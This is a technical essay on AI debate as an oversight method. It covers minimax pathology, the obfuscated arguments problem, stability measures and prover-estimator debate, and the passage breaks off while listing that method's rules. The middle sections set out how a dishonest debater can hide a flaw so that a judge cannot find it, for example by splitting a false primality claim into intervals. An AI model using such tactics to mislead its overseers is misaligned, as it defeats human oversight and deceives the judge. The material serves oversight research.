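In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) reported an infinite class of trees in which looking further ahead makes decisions "more and more random". Programmers had assumed that it improves play. The 1983 paper compares two simple board games in which players take turns cutting a board into strips and keeping one, until one square is left, and its value decides the winner. In P-games, which Judea Pearl invented, the value of each square is random and independent of the others. In N-games, a square's value depends on the sum of random numbers assigned to the moves that lead to it, so neighbouring positions tend to be similarly strong.

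Nau simulated 3,200 games of each kind for each setting. In P-games seven moves long with five options per move, a program that looked one move ahead picked the right move 59.4% of the time. Looking five moves ahead reduced its accuracy to 53.8%. In N-games of the same size, looking five moves ahead instead of one raised accuracy from 96.9% to 99.8%. With only two options per move, looking further ahead also helped in P-games, at least in games this short.

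Errors grow with depth in P-games partly because many winning positions have no spare winning move. Nau sets the share of winning squares so that the game stays balanced at any length. In a balanced P-game with two options per move, about 76% of the positions that the player to move can win have exactly one winning move, so s = 0.76 and two levels multiply a small error by about 1.5. Luštrek (2004), in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, tracks wins mistaken for losses and losses mistaken for wins through trees with independent leaf values. If the two sides have equal chances, the error at the root approaches one half as the depth grows, so the search becomes useless.

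Nau also proves a result for wide trees that allows limited dependence between the evaluations. In a wide enough tree, deep search almost always gives every available move the same top score, so the program has to choose at random. The equivalent in a debate would be a reward that no longer depends on whether the answer is right.

The contribution of a single choice is easy to isolate. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, consider a player with two options and an evaluation function that errs independently with probability e. If both options win, the program misjudges the position with probability e². If one wins, the probability is e(1−e), and if neither wins, it is 1−(1−e)². Only the last is larger than e. Such positions can't be avoided, because without them the other player could never win. (The middle figure is slightly too kind to an honest debater. It counts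 a false option that the evaluation function mistakes for a winning one, and an honest debater wouldn't use it.)

One remedy is to compare the error expected from searching deeper with the error from evaluating the position directly, and keep the result with the lower error. In simulated P-games with e = 0.1, this was the only one of three methods that did not get worse with depth. In debate, this would mean not splitting a claim when the split adds more error than it removes. Stopping early helps only where the judge can assess the larger claim about as well as the smaller ones, and debate is meant for questions where the judge can't.

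Chess programs do play better when they look further ahead, and researchers have offered several explanations. One, from Nau, is that neighbouring positions are similar. In Luštrek's model, positions have graded values instead of just "won" or "lost", and successive positions have close values. Looking further ahead then reduces the error at nearly all settings. Nau reports another explanation from Pearl, that some lines of play end early, at positions the program can evaluate reliably. Without such endings, the evaluation error in the games Pearl studied would have to fall by more than half with each further level for looking ahead to help. A debate also ends early whenever one side makes a claim that the judge can check immediately.

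All these explanations drop the assumption that every leaf is a separate, equally noisy estimate. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation errors are not independent in practice. An evaluation function that is wrong about one position is likely to be wrong about the positions that follow it. In a debate, this dependence makes AND nodes less dangerous, because the liar has fewer separate chances to find an error, but also makes OR nodes less helpful.

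### The probability of the weakest link

Pearl explains in *Heuristic Search Theory* that minimax treats the leaf estimates as if they were the true values and picks one of them, instead of combining them statistically. The minimax of several estimates is therefore not a good estimate of the true minimax. This was the mistake in one argument for looking ahead, which was that a program averages out more noise by examining more leaves.

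A judge who states perfectly calibrated probabilities at every leaf can still produce a score that is far too high for the root claim. Suppose a claim is true exactly when ten independent subclaims are all true, and the judge gives each subclaim a 90% probability. Whichever subclaim the attacker picks, the debate ends with a judgment of 90%, and a defender whose reward equals the stated probability scores 0.9. But the probability that all ten subclaims are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

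Pearl instead multiplies the probabilities at AND nodes and, at OR nodes, multiplies the probabilities that each option fails. This requires estimates for all the subclaims and assumes they are independent. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. An honest defender of the ten-part claim would then state 35% confidence in it.

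Pearl also defends minimax, in a way that depends on what the opponent knows. Minimax is a poor guide against an opponent who always finds the winning reply. It does better against a fallible opponent who shares the player's estimates, because that opponent will choose the reply the player expects. In the ten-part debate, an attacker who knew which subclaim was false and could show the judge why would keep the debate from ending at 90%. But the debate does not reveal that the whole claim is probably false if the attacker knows no more than the judge.

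### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Spare arguments are a form of redundancy, which engineers use to build reliable machines from parts that fail. The classic analysis is von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). The basic part takes three inputs and outputs the majority value, but malfunctions with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability at most η, the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η. This bound always holds, but it grows at every stage, so it can't guarantee that a long chain of parts is reliable.

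If the three inputs should all carry the same signal and their errors are independent, the bound improves to ε + 3η². One can arrange this by building three copies of a machine and taking the majority of their outputs. If ε is below one sixth, repeating the step keeps the error low. With ε = 8%, for example, it settles at about 10%. If ε is one sixth or more, the error drifts to one half and the output becomes worthless. As in the alternating tree, the error stays manageable over extra stages only if the parts' error rate is below a threshold.

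Von Neumann's full proof, which covers arbitrary machines, is more demanding. It needs ε to be below 0.73% and roughly triples the number of parts for each extra stage, which von Neumann calls impractical. The final error can't be lower than ε, because the last part may fail. Von Neumann avoids this limit by carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines and reading the result from the whole bundle.

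Redundancy reduces errors more when an informed debater picks the argument than when a majority vote decides. If three independent arguments each fail with the judge 10% of the time, a majority of them fails 2.8% of the time. A debater who knows which argument will work fails only when all three do, which is 0.1% of the time. But the liar also gets to choose. Von Neumann's parts fail at random and nobody chooses which signals go through the faulty ones, whereas the liar in a debate can pick, at every AND node, the branch where the judge is likely to err.

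Von Neumann also lets every part of his machines fail, whereas the judge in the alternating tree errs only at the leaves. His model is closer to a debate where the judge must also check that the subclaims together establish the claim above them. If the judge can get this check wrong at the root, perfect judgments further down don't remove that error.

Finally, errors in the redundant lines have to stay independent from stage to stage. When one line splits into three, all three carry any error in the original, so a majority vote among them can't correct it. Von Neumann therefore shuffles the lines of a bundle before each vote to keep lines with a common origin out of the same group of three, but debaters can't shuffle their evidence this way.

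## Flaws that neither debater can locate

In the debates discussed so far, the honest debater knows which subclaims are false. But a debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument for it is wrong. The debate may then end at a true leaf, and the false conclusion wins even though the judge decides that leaf correctly.

An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that both debaters know is there but neither can locate. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still gave it as the main reason a debate might reach a different result from an examination of the whole argument.

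### How the problem arose between people

The problem came up in OpenAI's debates about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The debaters understood the answers well, and the researchers chose judges who did not. In the later trials, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with a debate.

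The explicit rules for narrowing a debate had dealt with evasion. To deal with ambiguous wording, the researchers let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has happened since. With human debaters, a teammate could stand in for the copy. One tactic still worked after these changes: the dishonest debater gave a long argument made of plausible steps, and the honest debater couldn't find the mistake in it. The rules at the time treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw.

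As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they studied. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws other than looking at every node. This evidence is informal. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically".

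Barnes and Christiano also describe when the tactic works. A few flawed steps must be enough to invalidate the argument, and the argument must be too large for a simple search to find them. Since neither debater knows where the flaws are, the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. There must also be sound arguments that look the same. These are just as long and depend on nearly every step, and a dishonest debater attacks them by claiming that there is a flaw somewhere. Finally, the honest debater must be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

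Whether the argument is sound or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is reliable and the other says probably contains a mistake. Any step the judge checks will be correct in a sound argument and almost always correct in an obfuscated one.

### A number with a hidden factor

Alice claims that a very large number x is prime. It is the product of two large primes, and Bob knows that it isn't prime because he has run a quick test that doesn't need to find a factor. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 221 the remainder is 16, so 221 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 13 and 17. The Miller-Rabin test is a more reliable test of this kind, and it is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors of such numbers quickly, and RSA encryption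 depends on this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how Alice can exploit the gap. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. If she uses 100 intervals and stops at the square root of x, which is far enough to prove that a number is prime, exactly one of her claims is false. If she chooses the intervals so that each seems equally likely to contain the factor, Bob has a 1% chance of picking the right one. Alice then divides the interval he picks into 100 smaller ones, and so on. After five splits, the chance that Bob has picked correctly every time is one in ten billion. At the leaf, Alice claims that one particular number doesn't divide x, and the judge does the division and finds that she is right.

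Barnes and Christiano use a version with two intervals and add an honest argument for comparison. Bob argues that x is composite by presenting the test and a proof that it works. The proof has two steps: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right about composite numbers. Alice replies that one of the steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which, and Bob says the same about her intervals.

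They don't expect this example to defeat debate, because Bob may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of x. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Mathematicians have also believed some incorrect proofs for years.

Hiding a flaw doesn't require number theory. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition fails. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, and neither debater knows which. Alice can split both claims again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, exactly one of them false, and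 each is equally likely to be the false one. (In this bare form the leaves get longer rather than easier to judge, so the construction only shows how to spread the doubt.)

The dishonest debater looks for subclaims that are probably true if their answer is right, about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and that sound like something an honest debater would say. Some of these subclaims will be false, and each false one gives the dishonest debater another false premise to argue from.

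### The difference between 99% and certainty

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them. If the judge is certain of every step, the conclusion follows. If the judge is 99% sure of each step and the steps are independent, the probability that they are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the judge must be about 99.95% sure of each step. (As before, calculations without a named source come from none.)

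The physics debates had this problem. In the honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano published, the two debaters' probabilities for a leaf differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, a requirement Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable". These trees already had around 30 nodes, with less than half of each tree written out.

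If an obfuscated argument has one hidden flaw among 100 leaves, a calibrated judge should be 99% sure of each leaf. But the leaves are not independent, since exactly one is flawed, and the probability that all 100 are correct is zero. More generally, with one hidden flaw among N leaves, the judge should assign each leaf a 1/N probability of being flawed, and checking one leaf at random finds the flaw with the same probability.

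The judge therefore learns very little from a true leaf. Suppose the judge never makes mistakes and thinks it equally likely that a 100-step argument has no flaw or exactly one. The table shows how confident the judge should be that the argument has no flaw after checking different steps at random and finding them all true.

| Steps checked | Probability that the argument has no flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
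| 1 | 50.3% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 90 | 91% |
| 95 | 95% |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random. Li and colleagues prove a limit for the case where Bob, like the judge, can learn about a leaf only by asking for a human judgment on it. Bob and the judge together need at least 922 judgments to be right at least 95% of the time about whether 1,024 separate leaves are all true.

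If the judge makes mistakes, even a rejected leaf may be only weak evidence that the argument is flawed. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of true leaves and 1% of false ones, and rejects a randomly chosen step of the 100-step argument. The probability that the argument is flawed rises from 50% to only 66%, because the judge also rejects 1% of the steps in sound arguments. With an error rate of 0.01%, it rises to 99%. For an argument with N steps, the judge's error rate must be well below 1/N before a rejection is strong evidence of a flaw.

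The same applies to rewards. Barnes and Christiano point out that if a leaf is 98% likely to be true, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% will beat an honest one who says 98% in 98% of debates. They therefore scored the debaters' probabilities with a proper scoring rule. Suppose the leaf is 99% likely to be true, Bob says 99% and Alice says 99.99%. Under the logarithmic score in base 2, Bob scores about 0.014 lower than Alice in 99 debates out of 100 and about 6.6 higher in the other one, so he comes out slightly ahead on average. But if the argument is sound and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, the verdicts look the same, and Bob still scores higher on average for casting doubt on the argument.

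### Asking the opponent to point to the flaw

If Bob must find the flaw to win, Alice wins all but 1 in N debates by making an obfuscated argument with N leaves. Allowing Bob to win by saying only that a flaw exists somewhere would let him dishonestly defeat any long argument, including true ones.

Bob may have some idea where the flaw is. Suppose he must find one false leaf among 1,024 by choosing the right half ten times in a row. If he chooses correctly 90% of the time, he reaches the flaw in 35% of debates. To reach it in more than half, he must choose correctly at least 93.3% of the time. Extra computing time may help. A reply under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, suggests that weakly obfuscated arguments are common but that Bob can usually defeat them if he has more resources than Alice. Factoring is a harder case because the gap between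 finding nothing and finding a factor is so wide.

The post proposes that Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the prime example, Bob multiplies two primes of his own and shows the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims there is no factor in an interval where Bob knows there is one, he can reveal the factor and win.

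This requires Bob to plant questions that look just like the real ones, which he can't always do. Some puzzles ask for an input that produces a prescribed, rare output from a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be very hard to reverse. Bob can't prepare such a puzzle with a known answer, because finding even one answer is hard. A commenter asked why the copy couldn't say "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against Alice only if the planted question were about as hard as the original, and that the researchers had no useful way to make that comparison precise.

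### Judging the argument as a whole

Another reader suggested that the debaters write out their complete arguments at the start and then quote from each other's text. Barnes and Christiano had described something similar, in which a model trained to imitate a human judge checks every step of both arguments. This works against obfuscation because the flawed step is in the text, where the model will check it. But it only works for arguments short enough to write out in full, and debate was supposed to handle much longer ones.

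The checker must also be very accurate. If it misjudges 1% of steps, it raises about ten alarms on a flawless argument of 1,024 steps and about eleven on an argument with one flaw. Rechecking the alarms would remove only the random errors.

The judge could instead consider whether the argument looks suspicious overall, and the debaters could debate that question. But in the physics debates, an expert's suspicion might come from having solved many problems and feeling that this approach makes things messy, which is hard to justify to someone who hasn't solved them. Barnes told Filan that debate is bad at extracting this kind of knowledge. If a model's argument relies on a rule of thumb having worked on all its training data, the judge can't check this without going through the data.

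The judge could avoid the long argument by trusting the expert's overall confidence, but would then have no way to check the expert. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they can prove to that standard in steps a layperson can verify.

### Rejecting long arguments

A rule against long arguments that need every step to be right would stop obfuscation, but it would also reject many true arguments. For example, it would reject the argument that every function in a pull request works, even if the code had no bugs. One of the honest arguments about the iceberg had more than 20 nodes before any branch reached a leaf. Honest debaters may need long arguments even for claims they immediately see are true, because they have to spell out their intuitions for the judge.

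A limit on length would also reject some arguments that are safe to check by sampling. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 papers support it. If Alice says 66 do, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to change the result, and Bob has a good chance of finding one by picking at random. If she says 50 do, one mistake is enough, and it can be in any of the 50. Li and colleagues let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile in this sense, without having to find a mistake.

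This rule still rejects some true claims. If exactly 50 papers support the claim and all 50 are sound, Alice is right but loses unless she can find a less fragile argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the same limitation in prover-estimator debate, their response to obfuscation. In that method, Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims instead of pointing to a flaw. It rejects true but fragile arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

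## Stability: how far the conclusion moves when the leaves move

As the example with 99 papers showed, some arguments still hold after a few mistakes, while a single mistake can make others fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number, ρ, to limit how far errors about the subclaims can move the conclusion of one split in an argument tree.

Prover-estimator debate needs such a limit because a dishonest estimator could otherwise hide one large error in many small ones. Suppose a claim is the AND of 100 subclaims, all of them true. If the estimator assigns each subclaim a probability of 99%, each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing by disputing any one of them. But by treating the subclaims as independent, the estimator can assign the whole claim a probability of 37% and still look consistent.

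### The definition

Take one split, with q subclaims. Let z* be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and let M be the rule that turns a list of answers into a verdict on the claim above, such as AND or a majority vote. Now replace the correct answers with random answers z, some of which may be wrong. In a variant of the definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the split is ρ-stable if

P(zᵢ ≠ zᵢ*) ≤ ε for every subclaim i implies P(M(z) ≠ M(z*)) ≤ ρε.

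So if ρ is 3 and each answer is wrong at most 1% of the time, the conclusion is wrong at most 3% of the time. The 1% can be a judge's error rate or a debater's doubt. An estimator who gives a true subclaim 99% counts as wrong about it with probability 1%. (Doubly-efficient debate relies on a similar limit, called a Lipschitz condition.)

The definition restricts only each subclaim's own (marginal) probability of error. The limit ρε must hold whether the errors occur together, separately, or in any other pattern. This variant is not taken from any source. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit conditional probabilities instead, which gives different results when errors tend to occur together.

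For the AND of nine true subclaims, ρ is 9. The worst pattern is one in which the errors never coincide. Each subclaim is wrong on a different 1% of occasions, and the conclusion is wrong on all of them, 9% in total. (Calculations without a named source again come from none.)

The same rule can have a different ρ when the correct answers differ. If exactly one of the nine subclaims is false, the whole claim is false, and the verdict is wrong only when that subclaim passes as true, so ρ is 1. To find ρ, one therefore has to know the form of the argument and also know, or guess, which subclaims are true.

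ρ is at least 1 unless the conclusion ignores the subclaims altogether. If a set of errors that would reverse the conclusion occurs all together with probability ε, and no errors occur otherwise, then each answer is wrong with probability at most ε and the conclusion is wrong with probability exactly ε. So stability in this sense can keep errors from growing, but it can't guarantee that they shrink.

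### Two thirds of the trials

Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of its trials are favourable. If two thirds of them are, ρ is 4.

To see where the 4 comes from, take 300 trials, 200 of them favourable. Reversing the conclusion requires misreading at least 50 of the favourable trials, which leaves at most 150, or half the total. (Misreading an unfavourable trial as favourable only pushes the verdict towards the right answer.) If each trial is misread with probability at most ε, the expected number of misread favourable trials is at most 200ε. The probability that 50 or more are misread is then at most 200ε/50 = 4ε, because otherwise the average would be higher than 200ε.

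At ε = 1%, the conclusion is wrong at most 4% of the time. It can be wrong that often if the errors come in batches. Suppose that in 4% of cases a reader misreads 50 of the 200 favourable trials, chosen at random, and in the rest reads everything correctly. Each favourable trial is then misread 1% of the time, because each batch contains a quarter of them.

With many trials and a favourable share s above one half, the same reasoning gives

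ρ = s/(s − ½).

This is 2 if every trial is favourable, 4 if two thirds are, 11 if 55% are and 51 if 51% are. The number of trials doesn't appear in the formula. An argument that needed all 300 trials to be favourable would have a ρ of 300. So ρ depends on how one-sided the evidence is when the evidence is pooled, and on the number of subclaims when the argument is an AND of true subclaims. In the example with 99 papers, ρ is about 3.9 if 66 papers support the claim and 50 if only 50 papers do.

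Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn and see how much the overall result changes. This test catches some unstable arguments but can miss the combined effect of several errors. It would expose an argument that rests on a majority of 50 out of 99 papers, but not one that rests on 52, because 51 of the remaining 98 is still a majority. Yet three errors are enough to overturn the majority of 52, and ρ is about 17.

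### Sets of errors that overturn a conclusion

The smallest ρ for which a split is stable equals the split's fractional block sensitivity, a measure that predates AI debate. It comes from the theory of Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output.

The smallest useful case is a majority vote over three true subclaims, A, B and C. Misjudging one subclaim doesn't change the result, but misjudging any two (AB, AC or BC) overturns it. A set of subclaims is called a sensitive block if misjudging all of them together overturns the result. Block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that have no subclaim in common. Here it is 1, because any two of the pairs overlap.

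Fractional block sensitivity allows blocks to overlap by giving each one a weight. It is the largest total weight possible when the weights of the blocks containing any given subclaim add up to at most 1. If each pair has a weight of ½, the weights of the two pairs containing A, AB and AC, add up to exactly 1, and the same is true for B and C. The total weight of the three pairs is 1.5.

Multiplying these weights by ε gives a pattern of errors. At ε = 2%, A and B are wrong together 1% of the time, A and C another 1%, and B and C another 1%. Each subclaim is then wrong 2% of the time, and the majority is wrong 3% of the time, which is 1.5 times as often. Conversely, dividing any pattern of errors by ε gives a set of weights, so the two quantities are equal.

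No pattern of errors can make the majority wrong more often than 1.5ε. If each wrong subclaim counts as half a point, the total is at least one point whenever the majority is wrong, because at least two subclaims are then wrong. The average total is at most 3 × ½ × ε = 1.5ε, so the majority is wrong at most that often. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) defines the general form of this second quantity, the fractional certificate complexity, as the least total weight one can spread over the inputs so that every sensitive block gets at least 1. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) credits Tal (2013) with introducing both fractional measures and showing that they are always equal, because their linear programs are dual to each other.

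Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, order these measures, each no larger than the next: the number of single errors that overturn the conclusion, the block sensitivity, the fractional block sensitivity, and the certificate complexity, which is the smallest number of answers that settle the conclusion whatever the others are. For the majority of three true subclaims, the four values are 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.

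Fractional block sensitivity matters once splits are stacked into a tree. Gilmer and colleagues show that if one rule takes its inputs from copies of another, the fractional block sensitivity of the combination is at most the product of the two rules' separate values. Ordinary block sensitivity can exceed that product, and their paper corrects earlier work that overlooked the difference. For example, one rule with six inputs has a block sensitivity of 4, but when copies of it are stacked deeply, block sensitivity grows by a factor of about 4.5 per level.

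The gap is larger in a tree of majority votes. With three subclaims per split, depth 4 and all 81 leaves true, any two sets of errors that overturn the root share at least one leaf, so the block sensitivity at this input is still 1, as it was for a single split. But a suitable pattern of errors makes the root wrong about 5 times (1.5⁴) as often as each leaf.

### From one split to a whole tree

To find the effect of leaf errors on the root, apply the definition from the bottom up. If each leaf is wrong with probability at most ε, each claim one level higher is wrong with probability at most ρε. Those claims are the subclaims of the next split, which multiplies the limit by ρ again. After d levels, the root is wrong with probability at most

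ρ^d·ε.

The root therefore stays on the correct side of one half as long as ε is below 1/(2ρ^d). The derivation does not require errors to be independent, because the definition covers every pattern of errors at every split.

The table below applies this to three trees, each with nine subclaims per split, depth 4 and 6,561 leaves. The figures are calculated from the definition, not taken from a source. The calculation allows for the worst possible correlation between errors and assumes that every relevant split has the same ρ.

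| Rule at each split | ρ | ρ⁴ | Fewest wrong leaves that overturn the root | Leaf error must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, all nine subclaims true | 9 | 6,561 | 1 | 0.0076% |
| Majority, six of nine true | 3 | 81 | 16 | 0.62% |
| Majority, all nine true | 1.8 | 10.5 | 625 | 4.8% |

The value of ρ is the number of true subclaims divided by the number of errors needed to reverse the result. With six of nine true, two errors leave only four, so ρ is 6/2. With all nine true, reversing the result takes five errors, so ρ is 9/5. In the middle row, the splits below the false subclaims don't need to be stable, because mistaking a false subclaim for a true one only helps the correct side.

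The first row applies the δ/N rule to an attacker who can reach every leaf, with δ set to one half. A designer who wants the root to be wrong at most 5% of the time must divide all three limits by ten. The judge could then be wrong on at most 0.0008% of the leaves in the first tree, 0.06% in the second and 0.48% in the third.

Pooling the evidence relaxes the requirement by a factor of about 80 if six subclaims in nine are true, and by a factor of about 600 if they all are. Deeper trees still require a lower leaf error. If the most stable of the three trees were extended to ten levels, it would require a leaf error below 0.14%.

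### How pessimistic the limits are

The limits in the table are exact for the worst pattern of errors, but that pattern is strange. For the middle tree to fail at a leaf error of 0.62%, the judge would have to make no mistakes half of the time and exactly 16 the other half, placed so that two true subclaims fail at every split that matters.

Independent errors do far less damage. If all nine subclaims are true and each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 0.09% of the time. One level therefore reduces the error rate by a factor of more than 100, whereas the worst-case limit is 18%.

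Spare arguments may also not help when errors are correlated. In the alternating tree of width 2 and depth 10, with independent errors that both debaters could predict, a second sound option at each OR node raised the permitted leaf error from 0.16% to 32%. Under the definition of ρ-stability, the second option doesn't raise it at all. An AND of two true subclaims has ρ = 2, while an OR has ρ = 1 whether one or both options are sound, because two sound options may fail together. Five levels of each give a product of 32, so keeping the root error to 5% requires a leaf error of at most 0.16%, with or without the second option.

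Systematic errors are closer to the worst case than random ones. Errors at 16 particular leaves, about 0.24% of the 6,561 in each tree, overturn the second tree. A judge who judges 99.7% of the leaves correctly could still be wrong about all 16, and asking again wouldn't help. The third tree is much safer, because overturning it takes errors at nearly a tenth of the leaves.

Real trees also mix different kinds of split. The factors multiply along each path from a leaf to the root, and the path with the largest product sets the limit on leaf error. If three levels pool nine true subclaims and one level is an AND of nine, the product is 9 × 1.8³, or about 52, and the leaf error must stay below 0.95%. That is five times stricter than if all four levels pooled. The product is the same whether the AND is just below the root or just above the leaves.

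### Conditional and marginal probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues base their definition of stability on the rules of their debate. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, conditional on the answers to the earlier ones. He might say that the second subclaim is 90% likely if the first is true and 40% likely if it is false. A split is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing every conditional probability by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. The main theorem uses ρ = ½.

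According to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing the method, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

An example with two subclaims shows how much the choice between conditional and marginal probabilities matters. The coder in the pull-request debate cites two correct web pages about a library function, and either alone would establish the claim, so the claim is an OR of two true subclaims. Let ε be 10%.

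If each conditional probability may be off by at most 10 percentage points, Bob must give the first page at least a 90% chance of being right. He must give the second page at least a 90% chance even assuming the first is wrong. The probability that both are wrong is then at most 10% of 10%, or 1%.

If only the marginal probabilities count, Bob can say that one page was copied from the other, so both are right with probability 90% and both are wrong with probability 10%. Each page still has a 90% chance of being right, but the conclusion is now wrong with probability 10%. A limit on conditional probabilities rules out this answer, because Bob gives the second page a 0% chance of being right if the first is wrong, when the correct figure is 100%.

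| Two true subclaims, ε = 10% | Highest error of the conclusion if conditional probabilities are limited | Highest error if marginal probabilities are limited |
|---|---|---|
| OR (either is enough) | 1% | 10% |
| AND (both are needed) | 19% | 20% |

The choice hardly matters for the AND. The extra percentage point comes from patterns where the two subclaims are never both wrong.

An argument can count as very stable under a limit on conditional probabilities because its pieces of evidence would rarely fail together. A limit on marginal probabilities also requires the argument to hold up when they do fail together.

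With a limit on marginal probabilities, ρ is never below 1, so the doubt isn't guaranteed to halve at each level. If Bob gives every subclaim 90%, the limit guarantees at most 90% for the conclusion, and usually less. However, arguments whose errors accumulate get a ρ above 1 instead of failing the definition. In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes points out that the definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires a claim's error to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. It therefore rules out any argument that needs all its steps. Under the marginal variant, such an argument has a ρ equal to its number of steps, so the judge has to be more accurate when there are more steps. A marginal ρ shows how errors grow, but the proof that an honest prover can win covers only arguments that meet the original definition.

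### Pooled evidence and long proofs

Empirical claims are well suited to stable arguments, because many observations can often support the same conclusion. For the pull-request example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply good test coverage. The estimator may have low confidence that any one test shows much, but the tests together can still make it likely that the code behaves as intended.

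This replaces one argument with another. "Every function is correct" is an AND, and its ρ grows with the number of functions. "The tests show that the code probably works" pools evidence and can have a much smaller ρ, but it establishes less, since a rare bug can survive even when every test passes. If the bug is one an attacker would look for, the developer may need the stronger claim despite its instability.

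The opposite claim, that the code has a bug, is much more stable. One bug is enough to make it true, so the claim is an OR over the functions, and if it is true, ρ is 1 whatever the program's size. This is another way in which finding a fault is easier than showing there is none. The stability helps the honest side only if somebody can find the bug. If nobody can, the prover again faces a flaw that neither debater can locate.

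Long proofs are the clearest unstable case. If a proof needs all of its 1,000 steps, splitting it directly into steps gives a ρ of 1,000. Organising it into chapters and lemmas doesn't help, because three levels of splitting each claim into ten subclaims have a ρ of 10 per level, and 10³ is again 1,000. To keep the conclusion on the right side of one half, the judge must be wrong about each step less than 0.05% of the time.

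For mathematical subclaims, a machine-checked proof could replace the judge's step-by-step verdicts. In a system such as Lean, the prover writes the proof in a formal language and a program verifies every step. This removes the 1,000 steps from the argument tree and leaves the judge with the smaller question of whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in the debate. A prover could try to win by proving a slightly different theorem.

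Formal proof doesn't help with long chains of informal reasoning, such as the physics arguments in OpenAI's trials. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in those trials may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. But Barnes doubts that there is a compact, stable argument for everything a debater knows, and gives unsupervised translation, an example from Christiano, as a likely exception. A model that has learned a language without seeing any translated text may know what a sentence means because of countless small patterns across its training data, and no short list of those patterns would persuade a judge.

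In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposes a test for how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a proof from a textbook, which the judge can't see, and debate whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't tell which one is in the textbook by checking the steps. The honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and Pfau finds it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

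Stability alone is also too easy to achieve. An argument that pools a vast number of observations could be very stable but too large to examine. Barnes notes that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest.

Irving adds that the prover must know the answers to the subclaims. Without that condition, a mathematical trick would make almost any argument stable. The trick extends a table of yes-or-no values to a polynomial over a larger set of numbers (a multilinear extension), so that a single wrong entry changes most of the polynomial's values. Each of those values is then evidence about the original claim. But computing even one value can require the whole table, which may be far too large for the prover to work through.

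The 2025 post does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Brown-Cohen and Irving report only a proof that, under the original definition, such arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports each human judgment. They list finding weaker conditions for stability as an open theoretical problem, and finding independent evidence in real questions as an open experimental one.

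## Prover-estimator debate and the leaf accuracy it needs

A stable argument helps an honest debater only if the rules of the debate reward it. In prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) splits claims into subclaims, and Bob (the estimator) gives the subclaims probabilities. When an argument is obfuscated, Bob only has to spread his doubt over the subclaims where the flaw might be, without finding the flaw itself.

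Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the method in July 2026 to limit errors in marginal rather than conditional probabilities. As a result, ρ is at least 1, and arguments that need all their steps now qualify. But a large ρ makes the honest prover's reward small.

### The rules

Number the levels of the tree from d at the root down to 0 at the leaves. Alice starts by answering the question, and Bob gives the probability that the root claim is true. At every level from d to 1, the debate then goes through the same steps:

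1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
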